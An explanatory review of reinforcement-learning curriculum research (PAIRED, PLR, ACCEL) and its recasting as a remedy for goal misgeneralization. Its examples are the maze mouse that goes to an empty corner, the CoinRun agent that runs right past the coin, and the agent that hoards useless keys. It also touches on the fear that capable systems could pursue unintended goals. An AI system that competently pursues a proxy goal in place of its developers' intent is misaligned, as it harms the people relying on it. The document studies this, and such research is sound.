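# From robust capability to intended goals: how research on training curricula was restated in terms of goal misgeneralization

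## Training curricula and two ways an agent can fail

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot or video game character, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. A training curriculum is the changing selection of environments in which the agent practises. From 2020 onwards, researchers in a field called open-endedness wrote programs to choose or generate these environments. They named the method unsupervised environment design (UED) and presented it mainly as a way to make agents capable in new environments. Meanwhile, AI safety researchers were studying goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues brought the two lines of work together in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They proved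 that an idealized form of UED rules out goal misgeneralization, and found in maze experiments that existing UED methods usually made it less common but did not always prevent it.

### The mouse and the cheese

In one of those experiments, a simulated mouse searches a maze for cheese. The maze is a 13-by-13 grid, and a program puts a wall on each free square with a probability of 25%. The mouse sees the whole grid and can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. In almost all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. The researchers then test the mouse in mazes where the cheese can be anywhere.

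A level is a maze with fixed walls, starting square and cheese location. The mouse's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next move. Here the policy is a neural network, and a training program adjusts it over many episodes to make moves that led to reward more likely. The practice levels come from a training distribution, which sets how often each kind of level appears. The levels the mouse meets after training come from a deployment distribution. In this example, the two distributions have the same mix of wall layouts but differ in where the cheese is.

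Return is the total reward that an agent collects in an episode. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying the reward by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so a quick mouse scores higher than a slow one. If the shortest route to the cheese takes d steps and the discount factor is γ, the best possible return is γ^(d−1). For a 20-step route and a discount factor of 0.99, this is about 0.83. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return that the mouse actually gets. A mouse that takes 40 steps gets about 0.68, so its regret is about 0.15. If walls seal off the cheese, the best possible return is 0, so every mouse has a regret of 0.

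Suppose that the cheese is 20 steps from the start and the top-left corner is 15 steps away in another direction. One trained mouse runs into a dead end and pushes against the wall until its 128 steps run out. Another takes the shortest route to the top-left corner and waits there until the end. Both get a return of 0 and a regret of 0.83. An observer has to keep a second score to tell them apart, with an imaginary reward of 1 for the first visit to the corner.

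| Mouse | Return for the cheese | Regret | Return if the corner paid instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the cheese | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Gets stuck behind walls | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Runs to the empty corner | 0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The stuck mouse shows a capability failure, because it does nothing competent in the new maze. The mouse in the corner shows goal misgeneralization. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. If the cheese lay away from the corner in one training level out of 1,000, running to the corner every time would lower the average return by at most 0.001, and ordinary training may never correct so small a loss.

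The researchers never rewarded the mouse for visiting the corner. The reward matched the intended goal, but the mouse learned a different one. This distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which developers give a system an objective that doesn't match what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the two as separate ways an AI system can come to act against its developers' intentions.

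*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a description that fits what an agent does. The mouse in the corner can therefore have the goal of being there without containing a desire or any internal picture of that goal. This caution is reasonable, because real networks can behave inconsistently. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from an earlier version of the experiment, trained with the cheese near the top-right corner. In some new mazes the network went to that corner instead of the cheese, and in others it went to the cheese, so no single goal describes it well.

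Other agents are more consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 100 agents to seek objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in combinations that the training had not covered. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, similar to a chess rating. In about 90% of the pairs held back from fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The training did not require this consistency. For agents like these, a statement about goals is a useful prediction of what they will do in a new place, regardless of what happens inside them.

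### What the two communities wanted

Open-endedness researchers study systems that keep producing new and more complex tasks, behaviours or artefacts. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if it keeps producing things that the observer finds hard to predict but gets better at predicting by studying the earlier ones. Applied to training agents, the idea suggests an endless supply of tasks that stay just beyond what the agent can already do. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes the purpose of UED as gradually making the agent more robust and general. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind pursued general capability in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They built XLand, a space of three-dimensional worlds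 and games that a program can vary almost without limit. Their training process kept changing the tasks in response to the agent's results, and the final agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve. Plain training on a fixed distribution of tasks did not get that far. Each XLand player also observed a description of its own goal, for example to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An XLand agent therefore had to carry out a goal that the designers had stated, whereas the mouse has to learn its goal from the reward alone.

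AI safety researchers worried about what an agent might do with such competence. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. In the mouse's maze the two failures are equally bad, but only because nothing there is worse than missing the cheese. Shah and colleagues described an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. It got stuck when they turned its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected negative rewards, although standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The long-term fear is that a far more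 capable system could pursue an unintended goal at humanity's expense. Safety researchers therefore wanted to know, before deployment, which goal an agent would follow in situations where its training had not settled the question.

### Why both turned to procedurally generated games

A procedurally generated game builds each level at random within set rules, so an agent can meet an almost endless supply of new levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, released a collection of 16 such games, called Procgen, because they suspected that agents in older benchmarks were memorizing particular sequences of moves. To test this, they trained agents on the same levels in the same order every time. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents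 had learned almost nothing about the games in general. Even when levels were selected randomly, agents had to train on as many as 10,000 before they did as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. In Maze, one of the 16 games, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese placed at random in a maze that ranges from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares.

For open-endedness researchers, a curriculum could also steer a level generator. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which introduced UED, gave the example of a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. The developer cannot list every arrangement the robot will face, but can easily say which things may vary. An algorithm can then choose arrangements to suit what the robot has learned so far. For the mouse, a curriculum might begin with nearly empty grids and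 add walls as the mouse improves. The simpler alternative, domain randomization, draws levels from one fixed distribution throughout training.

Safety researchers needed the same games for a different reason. An agent that has only memorized its training levels will fail in a new one, and researchers can't infer its goal from that failure. Langosco and colleagues therefore listed varied training environments among the conditions for goal misgeneralization, since without variety an agent does not learn skills that work in new environments. They got that variety from Procgen's Maze game, keeping its random walls but fixing the cheese in the upper-right corner during training. The trained agent could find its way through mazes it had never seen, but when the researchers moved the cheese, it still went to the upper-right corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later rebuilt the game with simpler walls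 and made the top left the usual place for the cheese.

The experiment separates two kinds of variety that are often both called "diverse". Varying the walls teaches the mouse to navigate, while varying the position of the cheese teaches it where to go. A generator can supply a great deal of one kind and almost none of the other, so a curriculum that only builds harder walls could produce a mouse that navigates faster but still goes to the wrong corner.

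This makes an ordinary test result hard to interpret. Suppose a new curriculum raises the average return in unfamiliar mazes from 0.3 to 0.6. The curriculum may have taught the mouse to navigate better, so that it gets stuck less often, or to pursue the right goal, so that it heads for the cheese instead of the corner, or both.

Two further measurements would help to answer that. In test mazes with new walls and the cheese still in the corner, both goals require the same route, so any gain must come from better navigation. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, counting visits to the empty corner shows how many failures are competent ones. Researchers who care mainly about capability have little reason to count those visits. Dennis and colleagues let their curriculum place the goal as well as the obstacles, then reported how often agents reached the goal in unfamiliar mazes. That success rate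 does not distinguish agents that got lost from agents that pursued the wrong goal.

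## Environment design as training for robust capability, 2020 to 2022

In UED as Dennis and colleagues defined it, a developer supplies an underspecified environment, a simulated environment with some settings, called free parameters, left open. In a maze, these might be the positions of the walls, the starting square and the goal. In a robot simulator, they might be extra forces that push on the robot's joints from moment to moment. Choosing a value for every free parameter produces a level. In the 2020 definition, the free parameters affect how the environment behaves, but the rule for assigning reward stays fixed.

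An environment policy then selects the levels by mapping the agent's current policy to a probability distribution over levels. Formally, it is a function Λ: Π → Δ(Θ^T), where Π is the set of possible agent policies, Θ^T is the set of possible parameter settings over an episode of T steps, and Δ(Θ^T) is the set of probability distributions over Θ^T. Training alternates between picking levels to suit the agent and having the agent learn from them. Domain randomization is a very simple environment policy because it ignores what the agent has learned.

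### Three rules for decisions under ignorance

Decision theorists call a choice a "decision under ignorance" when its outcome depends on facts to which the chooser cannot assign probabilities. A developer who doesn't know which levels an agent will encounter after training faces such a decision. Dennis and colleagues matched three ways of selecting training levels to three classical rules for making these decisions.

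| Training method | Levels it selects | Decision rule | Policy the rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Any level, with equal probability | Insufficient reason (Laplace) | Highest average return |
| Minimax adversary | Levels where the agent's return is lowest | Maximin (Wald) | Highest worst-case return |
| PAIRED | Levels where the agent's regret is largest | Minimax regret (Savage) | Smallest worst-case regret |

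A small example shows how the rules can disagree. Suppose a generator produces easy levels 95% of the time, hard levels 1% of the time and unsolvable levels 4% of the time. The best possible return is 1 on an easy or hard level and 0 on an unsolvable one. Policy 1 is perfect on easy levels but fails hard ones. Policy 2 is slightly slower everywhere but solves both kinds.

| | Easy (95%) | Hard (1%) | Unsolvable (4%) | Average return | Worst return | Worst regret |
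|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.864 | 0 | 0.1 |

Policy 1 has the higher average, because hard levels are too rare to change the result. If unsolvable levels stayed at 4%, hard levels would have to make up more than 9.6% of the total for policy 2 to have the higher average. Maximin produces a tie, because it compares only worst cases and both policies get 0 on unsolvable levels. Minimax regret selects policy 2. Unsolvable levels cause no regret, because no policy could have done better on them, while failing a hard level gives a regret of 1 however rare such levels are.

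Dennis and colleagues also proved that the link between level selection and decision rules extends well beyond these three. Their theorem covers deterministic policies in environments with finitely many possibilities, and it requires a ranking of policies to meet two mild conditions. If one policy's worst result beats another's best, the ranking must not place the second policy higher, and it must treat policies as equal if they are certain to get the same result. Any such ranking is equivalent to maximizing average return under some environment policy, so choosing which levels to train on also means choosing what counts as a good agent.

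### The PAIRED algorithm

To select levels by regret, a program needs to know the best possible return on each level, and in most environments nobody does. Dennis and colleagues got around this by training a second agent for comparison. Their algorithm is called Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED, and it trains three neural networks together. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to use. The antagonist is the agent for comparison. The adversary builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

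1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze experiments it placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 wall blocks on a grid with 13 by 13 free squares.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates the protagonist's regret by subtracting its average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The program updates all three networks. The adversary and the antagonist earn more when the estimated regret is large, and the protagonist earns more when it is small.

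If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score 0 and the adversary gets no reward. It also gets no reward from a level that both agents solve equally well. If the protagonist fails both a short maze and a long one, while the antagonist scores 0.9 on the short maze and 0.6 on the long one, the adversary gets more reward for the short maze. Training therefore pushes the adversary towards the easiest levels that the protagonist still fails, then towards harder ones once the protagonist learns to solve those. A minimax adversary, by contrast, gets the most reward by making every level impossible.

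Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED leads to a minimax regret policy under two conditions. The three networks must have reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The adversary and antagonist must also be playing the best joint response to the protagonist. The proof does not show that training ever reaches such an equilibrium, and training with several networks often fails to converge.

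A further theorem gives sufficient conditions for every minimax regret policy to succeed on every level where success is possible. The conditions are that every return counts clearly as a success or a failure, that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of returns within either group, and that at least one policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

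Let G be the gap, and consider a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. On those levels, its return falls short of the best by at most the spread among successes, which is less than G. On an unsolvable level, the shortfall is at most the spread among failures, which is also less than G. Its worst-case regret is therefore below G. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least G there, so it cannot minimize worst-case regret.

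Dennis and colleagues showed with small tables of returns that neither of the other two rules, maximin and averaging, has this property. In one case, a policy gets 0 on both of two levels, and its rival gets 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks the policy that always gets 0, to avoid losing a single point. In another case, a cautious policy gets 75 on each of five levels, which counts as success. Each of five rivals fails on a different level, getting 0 there and 100 on the other four. Each rival averages 80 under equal weights, so averaging picks a policy that fails somewhere. Changing the weights does not help, because under any fixed distribution of levels at least one of the five rivals averages 80 or more.

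The theorem does not cover the maze experiments, because rewards for success varied too widely. An agent that reached the goal at step M of a possible T earned 1 − 0.9M/T, and an agent that never reached it earned 0. Rewards for success therefore ranged from almost 1 down to 0.1, a spread far wider than the gap of 0.1 between the slowest success and failure. An agent that fails a maze whose shortest solution takes nearly all the available time has a regret of little more than 0.1. A minimax regret policy could therefore fail such a maze if it already had a larger regret in another maze.

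### Replacing the adversary with a buffer of levels

The adversary was the hardest part of PAIRED to train. It had to place dozens of objects before it got any reward, and it adapted slowly as the agents changed. The methods that followed dropped the adversary and generated levels at random, kept the useful ones in a buffer, and had the agent train on them again.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, describe PLR, a method that scores each level after the agent has played it. Before each new episode, the program chooses whether to try a new level or replay an old one, and it replays high-scoring levels more often. PLR does not require control over the level generator. It only has to recreate a level from its seed, the number that determines how a random generator builds it.

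The score depends on how inaccurately the agent predicts its return. Alongside its policy, the agent learns a function V that predicts how much return it will collect from any situation. If the agent moves from situation s_t to s_(t+1) and receives reward r_t, the prediction error is δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t), where γ is the discount factor. For each step, PLR adds up the errors from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones, and then averages the absolute values of these sums over the episode. The score is low on levels the agent always solves, because it predicts its return well, and on levels it never solves, because it learns to predict 0. Levels that the agent has only begun to solve tend to score highest.

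Scores go out of date as the agent improves, so PLR also favours levels that the agent has not played for a long time. The probability of replaying a level is (1 − ρ)P_S + ρP_C, where P_S depends on the rank of the level's score and P_C grows with the number of episodes since the agent last played it. In the main experiments, ρ was 0.1 and a level's weight in P_S was its rank raised to the power −10, so the second-ranked level got about a thousandth of the weight of the top one. PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used scores and staleness together.

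Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on the 16 Procgen games, training agents on 200 levels of each game and testing them on unseen levels. PLR raised the average test return, adjusted for the games' different scales, by 28% compared with choosing training levels uniformly. The gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. In Maze, the game with the mouse and the cheese, the average test return stayed at 5.5. PLR became a standard tool, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses its sampling rule to choose which levels to replay.

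The original PLR rested on a plausible idea about learning but had no guarantee like PAIRED's. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) supplied one by treating PLR as a game between a student and two teachers, one that generates levels at random and one that selects old levels with high regret. If a fraction p of the student's training comes from the selected levels and the rest from random ones, then at equilibrium the student's worst-case regret exceeds the smallest achievable value by at most 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p), where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1, this margin is 0.2 when p is 0.9, but it is 1 when p is 0.5, which guarantees nothing.

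The margin disappears when p is 1. This led to a version called robust PLR, in which the agent updates its policy only on levels from the buffer. The agent still plays fresh random levels, but only so that the program can score them. An agent that replays levels half the time therefore learns from only half its experience.

Robust PLR also scores levels by an estimate of regret instead of the raw prediction error. One estimate subtracts the return the agent now predicts on a level from the highest return it has achieved there. This takes little compute, but the estimate stays near 0 on a solvable level that the agent has never solved. As with PAIRED, the guarantee applies at equilibrium, and nobody had shown that training reaches it.

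As an agent improves, random generation produces fewer and fewer levels that are usefully hard for it, especially when a level has many parts. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, addressed this by editing levels that had already proved useful. Their algorithm, ACCEL, trains the agent on a level from the buffer, then makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding a block, removing one or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program keeps the level if its estimated regret is high. The method relies on the assumption that similar levels have similar regret.

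In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms and built complicated mazes one edit at a time. The researchers followed one family of levels through 63 generations and tested agents saved at four points in training. All four could solve the level from generation 27, but only the two trained longest got a high return on the level from generation 63.

### Scores on unseen mazes

All three lines of work judged a curriculum by zero-shot transfer, which means testing an agent in new environments without further training. The researchers built test mazes that random generation would rarely produce, such as a grid of 16 rooms or a long winding labyrinth. The agents saw only a small area around themselves, so they had to explore.

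Dennis and colleagues trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at every test maze. Agents trained with PAIRED solved the labyrinth in 40% of attempts and the hardest maze in 18%. Agents trained against a minimax adversary solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained with domain randomization solved neither. In a separate experiment with a simulated hopping robot, a minimax adversary at full strength pushed the robot's reward down to 0 and kept it there, while PAIRED left the task achievable.

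The comparison with domain randomization was weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the random mazes had contained up to 25 blocks, whereas PAIRED's adversary could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. With that many blocks, random mazes were varied enough to teach agents almost everything the tests required. The researchers therefore ran their main comparison with 25 blocks for every method. The average return over eight test mazes was 0.2 for PAIRED, 0.4 for domain randomization, 0.5 for the original PLR and 0.6 for robust PLR. Robust PLR's average rose to 0.7 when it was trained for as many policy updates as the original PLR.

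Parker-Holder and colleagues tested agents on 12 mazes and reported the share of attempts in which they reached the goal. Each figure below comes from five trained agents with 100 attempts per maze. The results for PAIRED and the minimax adversary come from the 2021 experiments, which trained those agents for longer.

| Training method | Average over 12 mazes | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 5% | 0% |
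| PAIRED | 39% | 45% |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 45% |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 55% |
| ACCEL | 90% | 86% |

Results varied widely between training runs. On the labyrinth, robust PLR's standard error was 23 percentage points, so its lead over domain randomization there is weak evidence of a real difference. ACCEL's lead over robust PLR across all 12 mazes was statistically significant. ACCEL also led in much larger mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where its agents reached the goal in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's agents in 25%. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, a method people also use to solve mazes.

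These figures support the claim that selecting levels by estimated regret, and later editing them, produced agents that could explore unfamiliar mazes better than agents trained on random levels. They give much less support to the theory behind the methods, because PAIRED had an equilibrium guarantee but performed worse than domain randomization, which had none. The range of levels that a generator could produce sometimes mattered more than the rule for choosing among them.

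### What the framing took for granted

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reviewed the wider field in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They defined the aim as the highest expected return on a set of test environments after training on a different set, and return was the common measure throughout. They classed PAIRED as "environment generation", one of several ways to make training resemble testing. Another was to alter the images an agent sees.

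That measure takes the reward as given. If the reward describes what the designers want, a higher return is an improvement by definition. Kirk and colleagues discussed how hard it is to design a good reward and suggested learning one from human demonstrations. They treated this as separate from their survey's subject, which was how a policy carries over to new environments once it has a reward to learn from.

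The UED papers also interpreted a low return as a sign that the agent could not yet do the task. Dennis and colleagues wrote that PAIRED's adversary gains most from the easiest task outside the protagonist's "skill range". Parker-Holder and colleagues described high-regret levels as being at the frontier of the agent's capabilities. The mathematics does not require this interpretation, because under the theorem on success and failure, getting lost and walking confidently to the wrong place are the same failure.

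This reading was reasonable for these mazes. The goal could be almost anywhere, so no fixed location would have been a good substitute for it, and an agent that can see only nearby squares may fail simply because it never finds the goal. Parker-Holder and colleagues' other main experiment was less clear-cut. They trained a simulated two-legged walker on rough ground, with a penalty of 100 for falling. They suggested that agents facing too many hard levels may learn to stand safely instead of trying to move forward. Such a walker earns a low return, but it may be good at staying upright. This still differs from goal misgeneralization, because the training reward itself penalizes falls.

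Kirk and colleagues came closer to the mouse's problem when they discussed how training environments vary. Of the 55 sets of environments in their survey, 42 varied the starting situation, such as the layout of a level, and 20 varied the reward. None varied the reward alone. When the reward varies, designers usually have to give the agent some sign of which goal applies, since otherwise no single policy could do well in every environment.

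Kirk and colleagues also warned about factors that change together. In a simulator with adjustable friction and gravity, for example, an agent has no chance to learn how to handle new combinations of the two if training never varies both at once. The same reasoning applies to cheese that always lies in a corner. They presented such cases as harder tests of generalisation and recommended environments that let researchers control each factor separately. They also criticised reporting only one overall score, and asked for results on several test sets that each measure a different kind of generalisation.

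The choice of free parameters limits all these methods. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their methods could not be expected to prepare an agent for environments that the free parameters do not cover. For example, if a developer fixes the cheese in the corner, no rule for selecting levels can produce a level with the cheese elsewhere.

Dennis and colleagues did consider unintended behaviour. In the broader impact statement at the end of the 2020 paper, they listed unemployment and more capable automated weapons among the possible harms of their work. They wrote that many risks come from "the system acting unexpectedly in a situation the designer had not considered", and suggested that UED might help by automatically generating challenging environments and exposing troublesome cases before deployment. They hoped that continued work would help make the main impact of AI systems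 the one their designers intended.

"Acting unexpectedly" covers both an agent that gets stuck and one that pursues the wrong goal. The proposal uses regret to search for bad behaviour as well as to train it out, though the experiments tested only the training.

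## Agents that stayed capable and pursued the wrong goal, 2021 to 2022

In 2021, Langosco and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of unexpected behaviour. They used Procgen, which was designed to reward skills that carry over to new levels. In a standard Procgen test, the training and test levels come from the same distribution, so a pattern that holds in every training level also holds in every test level, and an agent can rely on it without losing points. The researchers kept the varied training levels but changed the test levels so that one pattern no longer held.

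### A coin at the end of every level

Their main example was CoinRun, a platform game that became the first Procgen environment. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues had designed it to measure how well agents cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right, beyond obstacles and moving monsters. Touching an obstacle ends the episode, and the coin is the only source of reward. Even after training on 16,000 levels, agents did noticeably worse on new levels than on familiar ones. But comparing performance on new and familiar levels could not show whether an agent was heading for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level, because the coin was always at that end.

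Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin in its usual place, then tested it on levels where the coin could be in any reachable spot. The agent still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so its score needs to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They thought the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and getting past obstacles. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent earned almost the same reward as before. The 2021 experiment was slightly less conclusive,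 because its agents missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it more often helped further. In the version by Shah and colleagues, varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. Training on thousands of different arrangements of monsters and platforms had not had this effect.

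### Moving right or moving to the wall

"Go to the end of the level" could still mean that the agent had learned either to move right or to reach the wall that the coin always lay next to. In training, both goals led to the same moves because the wall was solid and the episode ended at the coin.

To find out, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This is good evidence for "move right" over "move to the wall", though the researchers accepted that other goals might also fit the agent's behaviour.

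They found a different proxy in another part of the same agent. Their training method, like many others, uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, as the function V does in PLR. The critic's estimates guide the actor's learning. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The estimate peaked just before the agent reached the permeable wall and fell once the agent had gone through.

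The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Anyone inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues added that such a mismatch could give an agent the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Several years before these experiments, in 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano distinguished "benign" failures, in which a system performs poorly in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. He thought malign failures might be avoidable even in the worst case. One of his suggestions was to train an adversary to search for inputs that cause them, much as PAIRED's adversary later searched for levels with high regret.

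Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formal definition. They compared two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in an episode. One explanation is that τ came from an agent, a policy that pursues some reward function R. The other is that it came from a device, an unoptimized policy d that follows a fixed rule. Nobody knows in advance which reward function or which device to consider, so each explanation averages over many:

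p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt and η_dev are the prior probabilities the researchers assign to each reward function and each device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The same calculation can rank possible goals by how well they explain the behaviour.

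Suppose a mouse takes 20 steps along the only shortest route to an empty corner. Any of 100 squares could be its goal, all equally likely beforehand, and a goal-seeking mouse makes the best move 90% of the time. The corner alone then adds 0.9²⁰/100, or about 0.001, to p_agt. A device that picks one of four directions at random would produce the same route with a probability of about one in a trillion. Other devices would be more likely to produce it, but a rule that ignores the corner will rarely lead straight there.

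The researchers tested the definition on four kinds of trajectory in a 20-by-20 grid. The table's middle columns give the negative logarithms of the two probabilities, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
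| Wanders unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separated the wandering agent from the others, and low reward then separated the misdirected agent from the two successful ones. The researchers had scripted these trajectories to match the categories, so the test is weak evidence of how well the definition would classify a trained network. They also acknowledged that sensible starting probabilities for goals are hard to choose and that the computation soon becomes impractical in larger environments. In the games, they relied on watching the agents and on tests such as the permeable wall.

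Shah and colleagues added the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. Without this requirement, a CoinRun agent that could not turn back for a coin would count as having the wrong goal, even though it failed because it lacked a skill. They suggested calling an agent capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with a little extra training.

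Later work gives some evidence that these agents would pass. Armstrong and colleagues used their own algorithm to derive two candidate rewards from images of the new levels, and a person chose between them. Their agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels after 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen reward. The standard agent's original training took 200 million steps. In the maze, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* identified 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese. The researchers could often send the mouse to a different part of the maze by changing a single number in one of these channels, so the network was evidently able to navigate to places other than the corner.

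### Corners, colours and keys

In the maze, Langosco and colleagues tried to weaken the proxy gradually. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper-right corner, rather than always in the corner itself, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16 over a series of training runs. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

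The network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* came from this series and had trained with the cheese placed in a 5-by-5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance to the cheese was short, even after controlling for path length. Partly varying the cheese's position in training had produced a mixture of goals. The remedy had seemed much easier in CoinRun, where a small change was enough, so the 2% figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later measured more closely how the learned goal depends on training variety, using a simpler grid maze.

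In another experiment, the mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location was no longer a clue. It then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way. Nothing in the training distinguished finding lines from finding yellow things, so the choice was goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the mouse to find lines.

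Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze to find the cause of this preference. A digital image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel. When the researchers offered 100 agents a red line or a yellow gem, most had a strong preference for the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line. The agents differed only in the random seed for their training, which set their initial weights and their training levels. The researchers concluded that much of the behaviour came from an arbitrary choice of channel. They also noticed that shrinking the original game's images for the agent had made lines vanish about half the time and gems about 20% of the time.

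"It wants yellow things" therefore described the first mouse's behaviour fairly well but poorly predicted what it would do with a green line. Agents do not always favour colour. Brown and Young found that shape usually had more influence than colour on which new objects their agents pursued.

In the last of the 2021 games, the proxy was a useful step towards the intended goal. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then reversed the proportions, which left half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. When the agent did eventually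 open every chest, the detour only delayed it. This makes the game a milder case than CoinRun, where the agent often missed its only reward.

### What the failure requires

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to produce robust capabilities and a proxy goal for the agent to learn. They did not claim that these conditions are sufficient, because an agent may still learn the intended goal. They expected agents to favor a proxy when it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal. Humans, for example, tend to care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected them for reproduction.

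Goal misgeneralization requires robust capabilities, so a curriculum that teaches a lost mouse to navigate well removes one obstacle to it. The researchers thought both conditions for this failure were easy to meet, since most real tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many proxies for the intended goal. If they were right, the goal an agent learns would matter in more situations as capability training improved.

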